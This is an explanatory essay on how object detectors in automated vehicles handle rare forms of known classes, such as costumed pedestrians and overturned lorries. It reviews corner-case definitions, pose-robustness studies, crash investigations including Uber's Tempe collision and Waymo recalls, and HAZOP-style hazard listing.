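# Rare appearances of known object classes in driving data: finding, listing and testing them

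## What counts as a rare appearance of a known class

An automated vehicle identifies what is around it mostly with an object detector, a program that takes in camera images or lidar scans (lidar measures distance with laser pulses) and lists objects and their positions. The program is nowadays nearly always a neural network. Its developers decide beforehand which categories it can report, typically including pedestrian, vehicle and traffic sign. Each of these categories is a known class. A rare appearance of a known class is an object that belongs to one of these categories but has a form that seldom or never occurs in the detector's training examples. For example, a person in a full-body bear costume is still a pedestrian, and a lorry lying on its side is still a vehicle. A car that fails to detect the overturned lorry may well drive into it.

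Researchers mostly group such objects under the broader terms "corner cases" or "anomalies", which also include dead pixels, snow, stray animals and drivers who ignore stop signs. These categories are too broad for a safety analyst who has to list hazards and address them, because different hazards need different remedies. More training examples may solve a detector's problems with people in costumes, but they will not repair a camera with dead pixels.

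### Labels, boxes and scores

Before training, annotators draw a box around each object in recorded drives (a rectangle in an image, a cuboid in a lidar scan) and give it a class label based on the developers' written definitions. The recordings, boxes and labels make up the training set. Training then adjusts the network's parameters until its boxes and labels come close to the annotators'. The network learns what counts as a "pedestrian" only from the pedestrians in those recordings. As Bogdoll, Nitsche and Zöllner note in *Anomaly Detection in Autonomous Driving*, several well-known lidar detectors can report only the classes in their training set, whereas "open-set" detectors can also mark an object as unknown. A novel class is a category for which a detector has no label.

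To score a detector, testers run it on annotated recordings that they kept out of training. They count a box as correct if it overlaps an annotated box of the same class by enough; the usual measure of overlap is the area that the two boxes share, divided by the area that they cover between them. An annotated object without a matching box is a miss, and a box without a matching object is a false alarm. Two ratios follow:

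- recall = objects found / (objects found + objects missed)
- precision = correct boxes / (correct boxes + false alarms)

The detector gives every box a confidence score, and testers can choose the minimum score a box needs to count. Lowering this threshold raises recall and usually reduces precision. Average precision summarizes the trade-off in one number, the area under the curve of precision plotted against recall as the threshold falls. A perfect detector scores 1.

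Recall and average precision depend mostly on the common appearances in a test set, so they barely reflect how well a detector handles rare ones. In a hypothetical test set of 10,000 pedestrians, 20 are in full-body costumes. A detector that finds 9,600 of the people in ordinary clothes and nobody in a costume has a recall of 96.0%. One that finds the same 9,600 and all 20 costumed people has a recall of 96.2%. Testers can learn much more by scoring each form separately. *Improving the Intra-class Long-tail in 3D Detection via Rare Example Mining* (Jiang, Najibi and colleagues, 2022) compared two detectors at the robotaxi company Waymo, one trained entirely on human labels and the other partly on labels from another network. They performed about equally on common vehicles, but on large vehicles, which were scarce in the data, their average precision was 0.60 and 0.44 respectively.

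The operational design domain is the set of roads, places and conditions in which a driving system is designed to work, for instance the motorways of one country in dry weather. The list can leave out any object that cannot appear within that domain. This shortens the list less than one might hope, because a developer can keep the vehicle off snowy roads but can hardly find city streets where nobody ever carries something bulky, such as a wardrobe.

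### Long tails between classes and within them

A distribution has a long tail when a few items account for most of the data and many others are rare. Driving data have a long tail between classes. *CODA* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2022) presents a dataset of unusual road objects in which cones, barriers and similar equipment make up the majority, while some classes have only a few instances. Developers can correct for this scarcity because every object has a class label, so they can count the objects in each class. They show the network the scarce classes more often or give errors on them more weight.

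Counting labels doesn't help with the long tail within a class. Jiang and colleagues give the examples of pedestrians in Halloween costumes and irregularly shaped vehicles, which have the same "pedestrian" and "vehicle" labels as any others. A method that balances classes would, if anything, make the problem worse, because pedestrians are common and the method would reduce the weight of all of them, including those in costumes.

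Objects of a known class can look unusual in different ways. A costume changes a person's outline and surface. A person carrying a bicycle keeps their own shape, but the sensor registers the two as a single outline with wheels at chest height, and the label definition must specify whether this is a pedestrian or a cyclist. An overturned lorry presents its roof or underside to the traffic behind. Li and colleagues note that a state-of-the-art detector may fail to find an overturned truck on a motorway.

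It is harder to decide which signs count as rare appearances. A bent or hand-painted sign has an unusual form, but an ordinary sign on the back of a moving trailer is unusual only in its surroundings. Schmidt, Körner and Günnemann (2025) observe in *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases* that a known object in an unusual place behaves like an unknown object if the model depends on location, and is not a corner case if it doesn't. It is safer to list such signs until a test shows that the surroundings don't affect the detector.

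### A membership test

Three questions settle whether an object belongs on the list:

1. Does an existing label definition cover the object?
2. Is the sensor data physically clear, so that a detector with plenty of examples could recognise the object?
3. Is this form scarce in this particular training set?

An object is a rare appearance if the answer to every question is yes. The question about clarity rests on a distinction that Jiang and colleagues draw between rare objects, which the model handles poorly because it has seen too few examples, and hard objects, whose data are ambiguous, as when a parked van hides most of a person. More examples help only with rare objects. To screen out hard ones, they use a crude filter that keeps only objects less than 50 metres away with more than 200 lidar points. A team with different sensors would need different thresholds.

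| Object | Label covers it? | Data clear? | Form scarce? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog, where the labels are pedestrian, vehicle and sign | No | Yes | Does not arise | Novel class |
| Pedestrian in thick fog | Yes | No | No | Hard, not rare |
| Pedestrian who runs out from behind a car | Yes | Yes, once visible | No | Hazard of behaviour and reaction time |
| Person in a full-body costume | Yes | Yes | Usually | Rare appearance |

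Li and colleagues judge a detector's failure to report a dog differently from its failure to recognise an unusual cyclist. A detector trained on common classes cannot report a dog until its developers add a label for dogs, even if they collect ten thousand recordings of them. It ought to recognise an unusual cyclist, but often fails to.

Whether an object in fog counts as a rare appearance depends on how thick the fog is. In thin fog a person is still clear enough, so the training set lacks fog rather than people of that shape. Schmidt and colleagues compared three densities of artificial fog on Cityscapes, a set of street images without bad weather. As the fog thickened, the overlap between one network's predicted regions and the true regions fell from 75.8% to 73.6% and then to 68.5%. Fog changes the whole image, so it is better to record it under weather than to list "pedestrian in fog",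 "lorry in fog" and so on separately.

A pedestrian who runs out from behind parked cars is a dangerous and often-cited corner case. Schmidt and colleagues argue that the difficulty lies in how the vehicle adapts its behaviour, since the scenario is known and the risk comes from the hidden person and the short time to react. The remedy is to drive slowly past parked cars. If the pedestrian is also wearing a bear costume, the vehicle faces two hazards, and the costume still needs its own entry in the list.

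Scarcity is relative to a training set, so the same object can be scarce in one set and common in another. People under umbrellas are common on the road but may be almost absent from a set recorded in a dry summer. A team that spends a week filming costumed volunteers makes costumes less scarce in its data, even though they remain as rare on the road as before. Labels also vary between datasets. Li and colleagues describe a benchmark, BDD-Anomaly, that treats motorcycles as anomalous objects, although its images come from a larger dataset in which the motorcycle is an ordinary class.

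Region matters for the same reason. Li and colleagues drew their scenes from recordings made in Germany, Singapore and China, and the proportions of the four most frequent common classes differed widely among the three. Those figures concern classes, so they are only indirect evidence about forms, but Li and colleagues also say that the look of objects varies by country. A lorry with a heavily decorated cab might be common in one country's data and absent from another's. An analyst therefore cannot reuse a list from a colleague abroad, or from last year's detector, without checking it. Each entry has to include the training set it applies to.

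Calling an appearance "scarce" also requires a maximum number of examples, and published definitions do not settle what that number should be.

### Known objects in the corner-case taxonomies

*Towards Corner Case Detection for Autonomous Driving* (Bolte et al., 2019) gives an early definition of a corner case as a "non-predictable relevant object/class in relevant location". Its proposed system finds relevant objects with a network that assigns a class to every pixel, and judges predictability by comparing each video frame with a forecast made from earlier ones. This definition lets an analyst decide whether a moment in a recording deserves attention, but it suits costumes poorly because a person in a costume who walks steadily across the road is fairly predictable from one frame to the next. If the pixel-labelling network does not recognise the person, the check for relevance may fail too.

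Breitenstein, Termöhlen and colleagues (2021), in *Corner Cases for Visual Perception in Automated Driving*, sort corner cases into five levels, in rising order of how difficult they should be to detect automatically:

- pixel level: dead pixels, dirt on the windscreen, glare
- domain level: a change of place, weather or time of day
- object level: a single anomalous or novel object, such as a bear in the street
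- scene level: known objects in unusual places (a tree lying across the road) or in unusual numbers (a demonstration)
- scenario level: events that unfold over a sequence of images, such as a person stepping out from behind a trailer

An analyst can use these levels to decide what sort of automatic check might catch a case, and can use the short scripts given for each level to stage a recording of it. The costumed pedestrian is difficult to place. One person on a pavement is in a usual place and a usual number, which rules out the scene level. That leaves the object level, which is worded for things that are new in themselves. Yet the scripts for that level include a person with a rollator (a wheeled walking frame) and a person on crutches crossing at a traffic light, both of whom are clearly pedestrians. Elsewhere in the paper, Breitenstein and colleagues list the walking aids themselves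 as the novelty, next to a lion. The definition leaves it unclear whether such an example is an unknown object that a person is holding or a known object of unusual form.

An alarm for unknown objects is a sensible response to the lion. It is second best for the person on crutches. The detector should report a pedestrian, because the vehicle's forecast of what happens next depends on that classification.

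Heidecker and colleagues (2021) revised the scheme in *An Application-Driven Conceptualization of Corner Cases for Perception in Highly Automated Driving*. As Breitenstein, Heidecker and colleagues (2023) summarise it in *What Does Really Count?*, the revision includes lidar and radar, groups the levels into sensor, content and temporal layers, and adds a layer for faults inside the software, including missed objects. An analyst can use it to decide where in the system a case originates. The content layer still consists of changed surroundings, unknown objects, and known objects in unusual locations or quantities. It has no separate category for unusual form. A costumed pedestrian could be classified under the software layer, but only after the detector had missed one, so that layer doesn't help an analyst list such cases in advance.

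*Detecting Corner Case in the Context of Highly Automated Driving* (Heidecker, 2022) describes corner cases as scenarios or data that a dataset contains in small quantities or not at all. This description covers people in costumes or on crutches, but also snow and lions, so an analyst can use it to decide what data to collect but not to tell what kind of problem each case is.

### A definition from the training data

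Schmidt and colleagues, who work at the Technical University of Munich, one of them also at BMW, object to defining corner cases by example at all. For example, the scripts of Breitenstein and colleagues include a rush-hour traffic jam as an unusual number of known objects, but according to Schmidt and colleagues, BMW and Daimler have systems that drive themselves only in jams. Whether a jam is an anomaly depends on what the training set contains.

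They therefore define a corner case by probability. Let x be a new observation, such as an image, and y its correct label. The observation is a corner case if and only if P(x, y) ≈ 0, where P is the distribution of the training data. They then distinguish two types:

- A co-variate corner case has P(x) ≈ 0 and P(y) > 0. The input as a whole is unfamiliar and the label is not. Fog is the standard example.
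- A semantic corner case has P(y) ≈ 0 and P(part of x) ≈ 0, but P(whole of x) > 0. Something new appears in one part of an otherwise familiar scene.

(The last two conditions sit awkwardly together, since a whole image can be no more probable than one of its parts. The accompanying prose makes clear that "whole" refers to the general look of the scene.)

In that prose, semantic corner cases include "unknown derivatives of known categories" as well as unknown categories. The phrase describes rare appearances almost exactly, and better than any other definition here, but it conflicts with the formula. The correct label for a person in a bear costume is "pedestrian", one of the most common labels in the data, so P(y) is far from zero and the case is not semantic under the formula. It is not co-variate either, because the rest of the street looks normal.

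Finer labels could fix the formula. If "pedestrian in costume" were its own label, its probability would be close to zero and the condition would hold. But somebody would have to think of every such label beforehand, and Schmidt and colleagues present freedom from manual specification as a merit of their approach. It would probably be better to reverse the condition on the label and require P(y) > 0 while the object's own part of the image remains improbable. That amounts to the membership test's questions about labels and scarcity, but it doesn't require the object to be clear, so a strangely shaped blur in the distance would still pass.

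This definition does handle change well. Once developers add data to the training set, those data are no longer corner cases, and the analyst can recompute the list for every new version. But three photographs of one bear costume may make that costume no longer rare without teaching the detector anything about a person in a lobster costume, so it would be wise to test the detector before removing "costumes" from the list.

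The experiments are uneven in the same way as the formula. The results are mostly strong for changes that affect a whole image. One method distinguished Indian street scenes from Cityscapes images almost perfectly, scoring 99.8 on a scale where chance gives 50 and perfection 100, but it scored only 84.5 on artificial fog. Schmidt and colleagues show a few example images for semantic cases and refer to earlier work for the rest. The unfamiliar objects in those images are a frisbee and a bear, both novel classes. An analyst can use the method to decide whether a street scene as a whole lies outside the training data, but Schmidt and colleagues did not test it on an oddly shaped pedestrian in an ordinary street.

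## How scarce training examples lead to missed and misjudged road users

A gap in the training data leads to a collision only through several steps. The detector first learns a weak or wrong response to some form of pedestrian, vehicle or sign. On the road, it then misses the object or mislabels it. Other software forecasts the object's movement from that output, and the car brakes too late or not at all. Design decisions at any of these steps can contain the error or make it worse, so a crash into an odd-looking object isn't necessarily caused by scarce data.

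### A hundred boxes in ten million

Suppose that a training set holds 10 million labelled boxes and that 1 in 100,000 of them shows a person in a full-body costume. (All the figures in this example are invented.) That makes 100 boxes but far fewer people, because the sensors record many frames a second and annotators draw a new box around the same person in each frame. A track is one physical object followed through successive frames. At 20 boxes a track, the 100 boxes show only five people, and a model learns little more from 20 almost identical pictures of the same costume than from one.

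Training also puts very little weight on those five people. It works by reducing the loss, a number that adds up the network's errors over all the boxes. For class labels, the usual loss on one box is −ln p, where p is the probability that the network gives to the correct label. A confident correct answer adds almost nothing and a confident wrong one adds a lot. Suppose that p is 0.99 for every ordinary box and 0.05 for every costumed person:

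- ordinary boxes: 9,999,900 × 0.01005 ≈ 100,500
- costumed people: 100 × 3.00 ≈ 300

The costumed people contribute 0.3% of the loss, although the network is wrong about every one of them. Raising p on the ordinary boxes from 0.99 to 0.9901 would reduce the loss by about 1,000, more than three times the reduction from perfect answers on all the costumed people. A change to the network that slightly improves its answers on ordinary objects but ruins them on costumed people can therefore lower the total loss.

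Large networks sometimes have enough parameters to fit nearly every box in the training set, including the five costumes. But they can fit those five by incidental details, such as brown fur or the shopfront behind one of them, and the next costume on the road may share none of these.

The test set has the same shortage. If it is a tenth the size of the training set and has the same mix of objects, it contains an average of 0.5 costumed people and will probably contain none, so the developers may have no measurement of how well their detector handles costumes.

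### Rare objects and hard objects

More examples would help with the costumes, which are rare, but not with hard objects, which can produce the same sensor readings as other objects. Statisticians call the uncertainty from rare objects epistemic, because it comes from a lack of knowledge, and the uncertainty from hard objects aleatoric, because it comes from the data themselves.

A faint upright shape in thick fog could be a person or a post. If half of such shapes turn out to be people, the best possible answer is "50% pedestrian", and another million recordings will not improve it.

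One common way to tell the two kinds of uncertainty apart is to train several networks on the same data from different random starting points and compare their answers. The comparison uses entropy, a measure of uncertainty. For a yes-or-no question with probability p it is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

This equals 1 bit at p = 0.5 and falls to 0 as p approaches 0 or 1. The total uncertainty is the entropy of the networks' average answer. The average of their individual entropies estimates the aleatoric part, and the remainder is the epistemic part. Here are two invented cases with four networks:

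| Object | Probability of "pedestrian" from each network | Total | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape in fog | 0.50, 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Person in costume | 0.95, 0.95, 0.05, 0.05 | 1.00 | 0.29 | 0.71 |

The average answer is 0.5 in both cases. In the fog, each network's answer is close to 0.5. With the costume, some answers are close to 0 and others close to 1, because the training data didn't determine the answer and each network generalized differently. Training on more examples of costumes would bring the four networks closer to agreement. For the shape in fog, the remedy has to be either different sensor input, such as from an added thermal camera, or slower driving to reduce the danger.

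An odd viewpoint can make an object either rare or hard to recognise. *Not all Views are Created Equal* (2024), a study of nine large vision models, separates "accidental" viewpoints that hide an object's structure, such as a painting seen edge-on, from merely uncommon ones, such as a cushion seen from an unfamiliar angle. A lorry on its side in daylight is like the cushion. Its roof is large and fully visible, but it is difficult to recognise because few training images show a lorry from that direction.

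### Familiar vehicles in strange poses

*Strike (with) a Pose* (Alcorn, Li and colleagues, 2018) shows how much an unfamiliar pose alone can matter. The experiment used 30 detailed 3D models of objects found in traffic, 20 of them vehicles and the rest items such as traffic lights. All belonged to classes that Inception-v3, an image classifier from Google, had learned from 1.2 million photographs. The classifier gives a whole image one of 1,000 labels and doesn't have to find the object first. Inception-v3 correctly labelled 83.23% of the images rendered in ordinary views against a plain background, compared with 77.45% of real photographs, so the artificial look of the images cannot explain the later failures.

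Alcorn and colleagues then turned and shifted each model at random. For the median object, the classifier labelled only 3.09% of the resulting images correctly. Lighting made little difference. The 3.09% figure comes from random poses, although the 2023 textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* presents the experiment as an attack in which an adversary picks the pose.

The 3.09% is not an estimate of how often a car would fail. Random rotation shows a school bus upside down as often as upright, which doesn't happen on real roads. Some positions also put the object far from the camera, and the correct answers came mostly from nearby objects, so some failures probably occurred because the images were hard. Any wrong label counted as a complete failure, even if it named another vehicle. The tests with small changes are more relevant to driving. They started from poses that the classifier had labelled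 correctly, and for a typical object, a tilt of only about 8° was enough to cause an error.

Alcorn and colleagues note two explanations for these failures, and both may be true. People photograph vehicles from a few customary angles, so the training set lacks the others. The network may also fail easily on poses close to those it has seen often. The finding about small tilts suggests that this scarcity is not the only cause.

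They also tried to reduce these errors by retraining AlexNet, an older classifier, on the original photographs plus images of the 30 models in poses that had caused errors. Its median error on new poses of those models fell from 99.67% to 6.7%, but on seven other models kept out of the retraining, it fell only from 99.81% to 89.2%. The network had mostly learned about particular objects rather than what vehicles look like from unusual angles. Alcorn and colleagues acknowledge that using many more models might have produced a better result. Still, a team that trains a system on footage of one overturned lorry from every side should expect good results on that lorry but can't assume them on others.

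Later classifiers did much better with far more data. *Progress and limitations of deep networks to recognize objects in unusual poses* (2022) reports that very large networks trained on hundreds of millions or billions of images were "quite robust" to unusual poses. One of the best, a version of EfficientNet, failed on 14.5% of random poses. The objects and poses differed from those of 2018, so the two results aren't strictly comparable, but the improvement is clearly large. According to the same paper, collecting images of unusual poses at that scale would be difficult in practice.

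Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues (2024) made a more demanding comparison in *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses*. They rendered 51 everyday objects upright and rotated, and asked people and networks to choose between the correct label and a plausible wrong one, so guessing would score 50%. The networks included vision-language models, which take images and text as input.

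| Who or what answered | Upright | Rotated |
|---|---|---|
| Five vision networks, average | 99.6% | 67.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.1% | 62.5% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 84.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 100% | 97.7% |
| People, unlimited time | 98.0% | 98.9% |
| People, image shown for 40 milliseconds | 90.2% | 69.8% |

The rotated images are harder than a random sample, because Ollikka and colleagues deliberately included 45 on which EfficientNet had failed. On the other 51, the five vision networks averaged 80.0%.

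People with unlimited time were almost always right, so the images contained enough information. In the sense used here, these objects were rare for the networks rather than hard. The result for Gemini 1.5 Flash shows that a network can close the gap, but Ollikka and colleagues couldn't establish why it did so well. It may have had different training data or made better use of the two labels offered, which the pure vision networks couldn't take into account. Only the first explanation would be evidence that training data solved the problem.

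Those models date from 2024, and newer ones have replaced them. Tests from late 2025 measured related abilities, not object naming. *Seeing Across Views* (2025) tested vision-language models on spatial questions about scenes with robots. Turning the images from the fixed cameras upside down lowered GPT-5's accuracy by 18.73%, the largest drop of any model tested. *Evaluating Foundation Models' 3D Understanding Through Multi-View Correspondence Analysis* (2025) found that vision models typically did worse as the viewpoint moved away from the reference views, though some handled the change much better than others. Unusual orientation therefore still affected strong models in 2025, but neither result shows that a current model would fail to name an overturned lorry. A good result from a large vision-language model also wouldn't automatically carry over to a car's detector, which has to process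 many frames a second on an onboard computer.

Both pose experiments also showed that networks tend to make similar errors, so agreement between them doesn't prove that an object is familiar, though disagreement is a useful sign that it is rare. Alcorn and colleagues took poses that Inception-v3 had labelled wrongly with at least 0.9 confidence and showed them to two other classifiers trained on the same photographs, which got 99.9% and 99.4% of them wrong. YOLOv3, an object detector trained on a different set of photographs, got 75.5% wrong. Ollikka and colleagues likewise found that networks' errors resembled one another more than they resembled people's. Four networks trained on the same recordings might therefore all give the costumed person a probability of 0.05, and the estimated epistemic uncertainty would be close to zero.

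### From the detector's output to the brakes

The detector discards any box whose confidence score is below a chosen threshold, so the software can miss an unfamiliar object that the sensors recorded clearly. A tracker links the remaining boxes from frame to frame and calculates each object's speed and direction from its changes in position. Another program forecasts where each object will go, often by combining its past movement with assumptions about its class, such as that vehicles keep to their lanes. The planner then chooses a path and speed that avoid the forecast positions.

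An error at an early stage may do no harm. A car that labels an overturned lorry as a building can still stop if it recognises that something solid is in the lane. A car can also label an object correctly and still hit it because the forecast was wrong. Each crash below therefore raises the question of whether a detector trained on plenty of examples would have prevented it and, if not, what else would have had to change.

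### The overturned lorry in Taiwan

On 1 June 2020 a Tesla Model 3 drove into the roof of a lorry lying on its side across a motorway in Taiwan. The driver told police he was travelling at around 110 km/h with Autopilot on, according to Taiwan English News' *Tesla on autopilot crashes into overturned truck*. Autopilot is Tesla's driver-assistance system, which steers within a lane and brakes for obstacles but requires the driver to keep watching the road. The driver braked when he saw the lorry, but too late to stop. Nobody was hurt. Traffic-camera footage, which Fox News described in *Tesla smashes into overturned truck while on Autopilot, report says* (2020), shows another vehicle slowing and driving around the lorry.

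*Tesla Model 3 drives straight into overturned truck* (Gizmodo, 2020) describes a crash in daylight and clear weather that looks like a typical missed detection of a rare appearance. Lorries are a known class, and the overturned lorry's roof was in plain view, so it was not hard to see. But very few training images show a lorry's roof at road level.

However, the cause remains unproven. CleanTechnica's *The Latest "My Tesla Ran Into A Really Big Truck While On Autopilot" Kerfuffle* (2020) pointed out the next day that nobody had yet analysed the car's data recorder. Even the claim that Autopilot was on came from the driver. Gizmodo noted that Autopilot had failed before with large, immobile objects, which suggests another possible cause. Many driver-assistance systems give little weight to stationary radar echoes, because bridges and overhead signs produce them constantly and a car that braked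 for each one would be dangerous. If such a filter was to blame, the car might also have hit an upright lorry parked in the same lane, and training on more pictures of lorry roofs might not have helped.

A closed-track test could separate the two explanations. A team would drive a car towards a full-size dummy lorry, once upright and once on its side, keeping the position, lighting and speed the same. If the system failed only when the lorry was on its side, the cause would probably be the lorry's appearance. If it failed both times, the cause would probably be how it handles stationary objects. Until someone has run such a test, the Taiwan crash justifies putting overturned lorries on the list, but it is weak evidence that scarce data cause crashes.

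### The person pushing a bicycle in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, in Tempe, Arizona, a Volvo with Uber's experimental automated driving system struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road away from any crosswalk. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the last seconds from the car's data in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The system could label an object as a vehicle, pedestrian, bicyclist or "other", which meant unknown. It detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was about 107 metres away, but never labelled her as a pedestrian.

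| Seconds before impact | Label | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (from radar) | None |
| 5.2 | Other (from lidar, as are all later labels) | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Moving along the lane to the left of the car |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Changes several times between vehicle and other | Changes between stationary and moving along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
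| 2.5 | Bicycle | Moving along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, fully in its path |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | Unchanged; the car sounds a warning and plans a gradual slowdown |

Two faults produced the wrong forecasts. The system based each forecast on the object's earlier positions and a goal derived from its label. Whenever the label changed, the system discarded those positions. It couldn't calculate a speed from the one position it had left, so it treated a woman who was walking steadily across the road as stationary. This explains the "stationary" entries at 4.2 and 2.6 seconds. When a label lasted a little longer, the system had enough positions to calculate her movement, but it applied the goal for the wrong label. The goal for vehicles and bicycles in a traffic lane was to travel along that lane, so the system forecast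 that she would pass safely to the left. An object labelled "other" had no goal, and the system ignored it unless it was directly in the car's path.

For several of these seconds, the car had enough room to stop. At 3.9 seconds before impact, it was about 74 metres away and travelling at 44.8 mph (20 metres per second). The system could brake at up to 7 m/s² and could increase its braking by no more than 5 m/s² each second. Within those limits, it needed about 42 metres to stop, not counting any delay in the software. The sensors had detected her in time, but the software misinterpreted their data.

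The system finally forecast a collision 1.2 seconds before impact, when only about 22 metres remained. It was designed to suppress braking for one second after detecting an emergency. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, Uber told investigators that false alarms might otherwise cause extreme manoeuvres. After that second, the system would brake hard only if this could still prevent the collision. If hard braking could only reduce the severity of the impact, the system sounded a warning and slowed down gradually. Uber had also switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking during automated driving, partly because the two sets of radars could interfere with each other.

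It is unclear how much scarce data contributed. Someone pushing a bicycle has an outline that combines two classes, and a detector that has seen few examples would be expected to give an unstable label. But the NTSB does not report how many such people the training data contained, and the darkness may also have made the person hard to recognize. Uber's design made no provision for people crossing away from crosswalks, although its test cars had driven the route about 50,000 times and its operators told investigators that they routinely met such pedestrians.

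Accounts of the crash disagree on whether the system could recognize pedestrians away from a crosswalk. According to an NTSB document quoted by NBC Boston, it could not label anything as a pedestrian unless it was near a crosswalk. If so, more training images would not have produced the correct label in the middle of the block. The NTSB's final analysis makes the weaker claim that the system could identify pedestrians there but did not assign them the goal of crossing. It might still forecast such a crossing from a person's measured speed, provided that the label stayed "pedestrian" throughout. If the final analysis is right, a detector trained on many more examples might have kept the label stable and perhaps prevented this death.

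More images alone would not have removed the fault on either reading. The software would still have discarded an object's history each time its label changed, and would have done the same with the next object it could not label consistently, such as someone pushing a wheelchair or a market stall. After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep earlier positions when a label changed, allow for pedestrians who cross anywhere, and no longer suppress emergency braking. In Uber's simulation, software with these changes labelled Herzberg correctly 4.5 seconds before the original moment of impact and began to brake more than 4 seconds before it. But that version also contained other changes, so the simulation cannot show which of them mattered most.

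The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road because she was looking at her phone. It listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment and poor oversight of operators among the contributing factors. It also found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. The probable-cause finding does not mention scarce training data, but a safety analyst can still list "person pushing a bicycle" as a rare appearance. The entry should record that the remedy includes improving the tracker and the forecast as well as collecting more recordings.

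### Towed and articulated vehicles

In Tempe, the forecast was wrong because the label was wrong, but a forecast can also fail when the label is correct. In December 2023, two Waymo cars struck the same pickup while a tow truck was pulling it backwards. Waymo then recalled the software of 444 vehicles, according to *ADS Software Error May Cause Crash* (2024), a letter from the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA. The letter describes the fault in one sentence, which states that the system "may inaccurately predict the movement of a towed vehicle", and does not describe the collisions.

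Nearly every moving vehicle in a set of recordings travels in the direction it faces. A forecasting program trained on those recordings probably learns this pattern, and so predicts the wrong direction for a pickup facing backwards. This can happen even if the detector finds the pickup and labels it perfectly. In that case, the scarce examples are missing from the data used to train the forecasting program, and a team that counts only the detector's boxes would overlook the gap.

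A fixed rule could have caused the same error. If engineers had written the assumption about direction into the software, more recordings would not have changed it. NHTSA's letter doesn't show which explanation is correct. In either case, a check that compared the forecast with the pickup's actual movement over the preceding second could have exposed the mismatch.

It also matters that two cars hit the same pickup. Cars in a robotaxi fleet run the same software, so if one misjudges an object, the others probably will too. Human drivers differ, so one driver's misjudgement is a poor guide to what the next driver will do. A fleet of several hundred cars can meet a form every week that each car meets only once in ten years.

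An articulated bus raises a similar difficulty because its two halves can point in different directions, so no single heading describes it. In March 2023, a Cruise robotaxi ran into the back of one in San Francisco. Articulated buses are common in that city, so a shortage of recordings is a weak explanation for the crash. It is more plausible that the software's design was at fault because it represented the bus in a way that didn't suit it.

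### Ramp closure signs and closed lanes

Driving systems can miss or misjudge signs and road layouts in the same way they do vehicles, though the published descriptions of these failures are less precise. In June 2026 Waymo recalled 3,871 robotaxis because they could drive into closed construction zones on motorways. Motor1's *Waymo Is Facing A Major Recall Over A Dangerous Driving Glitch* (2026) reports at least 13 incidents, six in Phoenix and seven in San Francisco. According to Geo News' *Google's self-driving robotaxis recalled again after software issue* (2026), the cars "did not recognise and drove past ramp closure signs".

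If "recognise" is meant literally, the recall concerns rare appearances of the sign class. Work crews put up temporary closure signs in varying positions, with cones and barriers that differ from site to site. A detector could have been trained on thousands of closure signs and still lack examples of the arrangement in front of it. But the word could equally mean that the software read the sign and failed to connect it with the ramp the car was about to take. More images would help only if the software failed to detect the sign.

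Waymo could also, in principle, have marked the closures on the cars' maps in advance, since Geo News describes the construction zones as pre-planned. A car with that information would have stayed off the ramp even if its detector had missed every sign.

Waymo later resumed its motorway service, but the problem came back in another form. On 19 November 2026 it filed two more recalls, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. One concerns cars that may, in unusual circumstances, enter a closed motorway lane and continue along it. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* (2026) reports eight incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, in a fleet of 4,488 vehicles. None caused a collision. When Waymo filed the recall, it had stopped driving on motorways and was still working on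 a remedy.

It is unclear from the published descriptions of the closed-lane recall whether the cars failed to recognise the closures or recognised them and planned badly, so the present evidence doesn't justify counting these incidents as detection failures. They do show that a remedy for one group of closures may not cover the next, which is a familiar problem with a long tail of rare cases.

The other November recall concerns a case where recognition evidently worked. In May 2026 a Waymo car stopped at an intersection when a police officer signalled it to. Traffic then briefly blocked its view of the officer. According to AutoSpies, the car rolled forward once the intersection looked clear and collided with a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction. More pictures of police officers would not have corrected this, because the car should have continued to act on the signal after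 losing sight of the officer, much as Uber's software should have kept Herzberg's earlier positions when her label changed.

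## Generating cases with guidewords and attributes

The crashes in Taiwan and Tempe gave the analyst two entries, an overturned lorry and a person pushing a bicycle. Waiting for more crashes to extend the list would be slow and harmful. Brainstorming is quicker, but people tend to think of the same few striking examples, and the group can't tell afterwards which parts of the problem it missed. Safety engineers in other industries have long used a more systematic method called HAZOP (hazard and operability study).

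### From pipework to pictures

HAZOP comes from the chemical process industry, where engineers have used it for about 50 years. A team of specialists sets the scope of the study, divides the plant into elements, considers how each could deviate from its intended operation, and records the hazards, causes and remedies (Qi, Ryan Conmy and colleagues, 2022, *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems*).

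The team finds deviations by combining attributes with guidewords. If the attribute is the flow of coolant through a pipe, NO suggests a blockage, MORE suggests a valve stuck open, and REVERSE suggests coolant running backwards. Some combinations are meaningless, and the team skips them. Unlike a brainstorming session, this produces a grid that lets anyone see what the team has considered.

Zendel, Murschitz and colleagues applied the method to computer vision in *CV-HAZOP* (2015). They treated vision as a flow of information. Light leaves a source, passes through a medium such as air or rain, meets an object and reaches an observer (the camera), which turns it into data for an algorithm. A hazard is anything that causes information to be lost on the way. They recorded each hazard where the loss first occurs, so an odd-looking lorry belongs under "object" even though the error appears in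 the algorithm's output.

They split the observer into its optics and its electronics, and added a location called "Objects" for interactions between objects. That made seven locations with a total of 52 parameters, such as texture or position. Crossing these with 17 guidewords gave 884 combinations. At least three people covered each location, and the contributors then compared their results. The work took nine experts one year, according to a short account by Zendel, Murschitz and Humenberger. It produced 947 entries, more than 884 because one combination can have several meanings.

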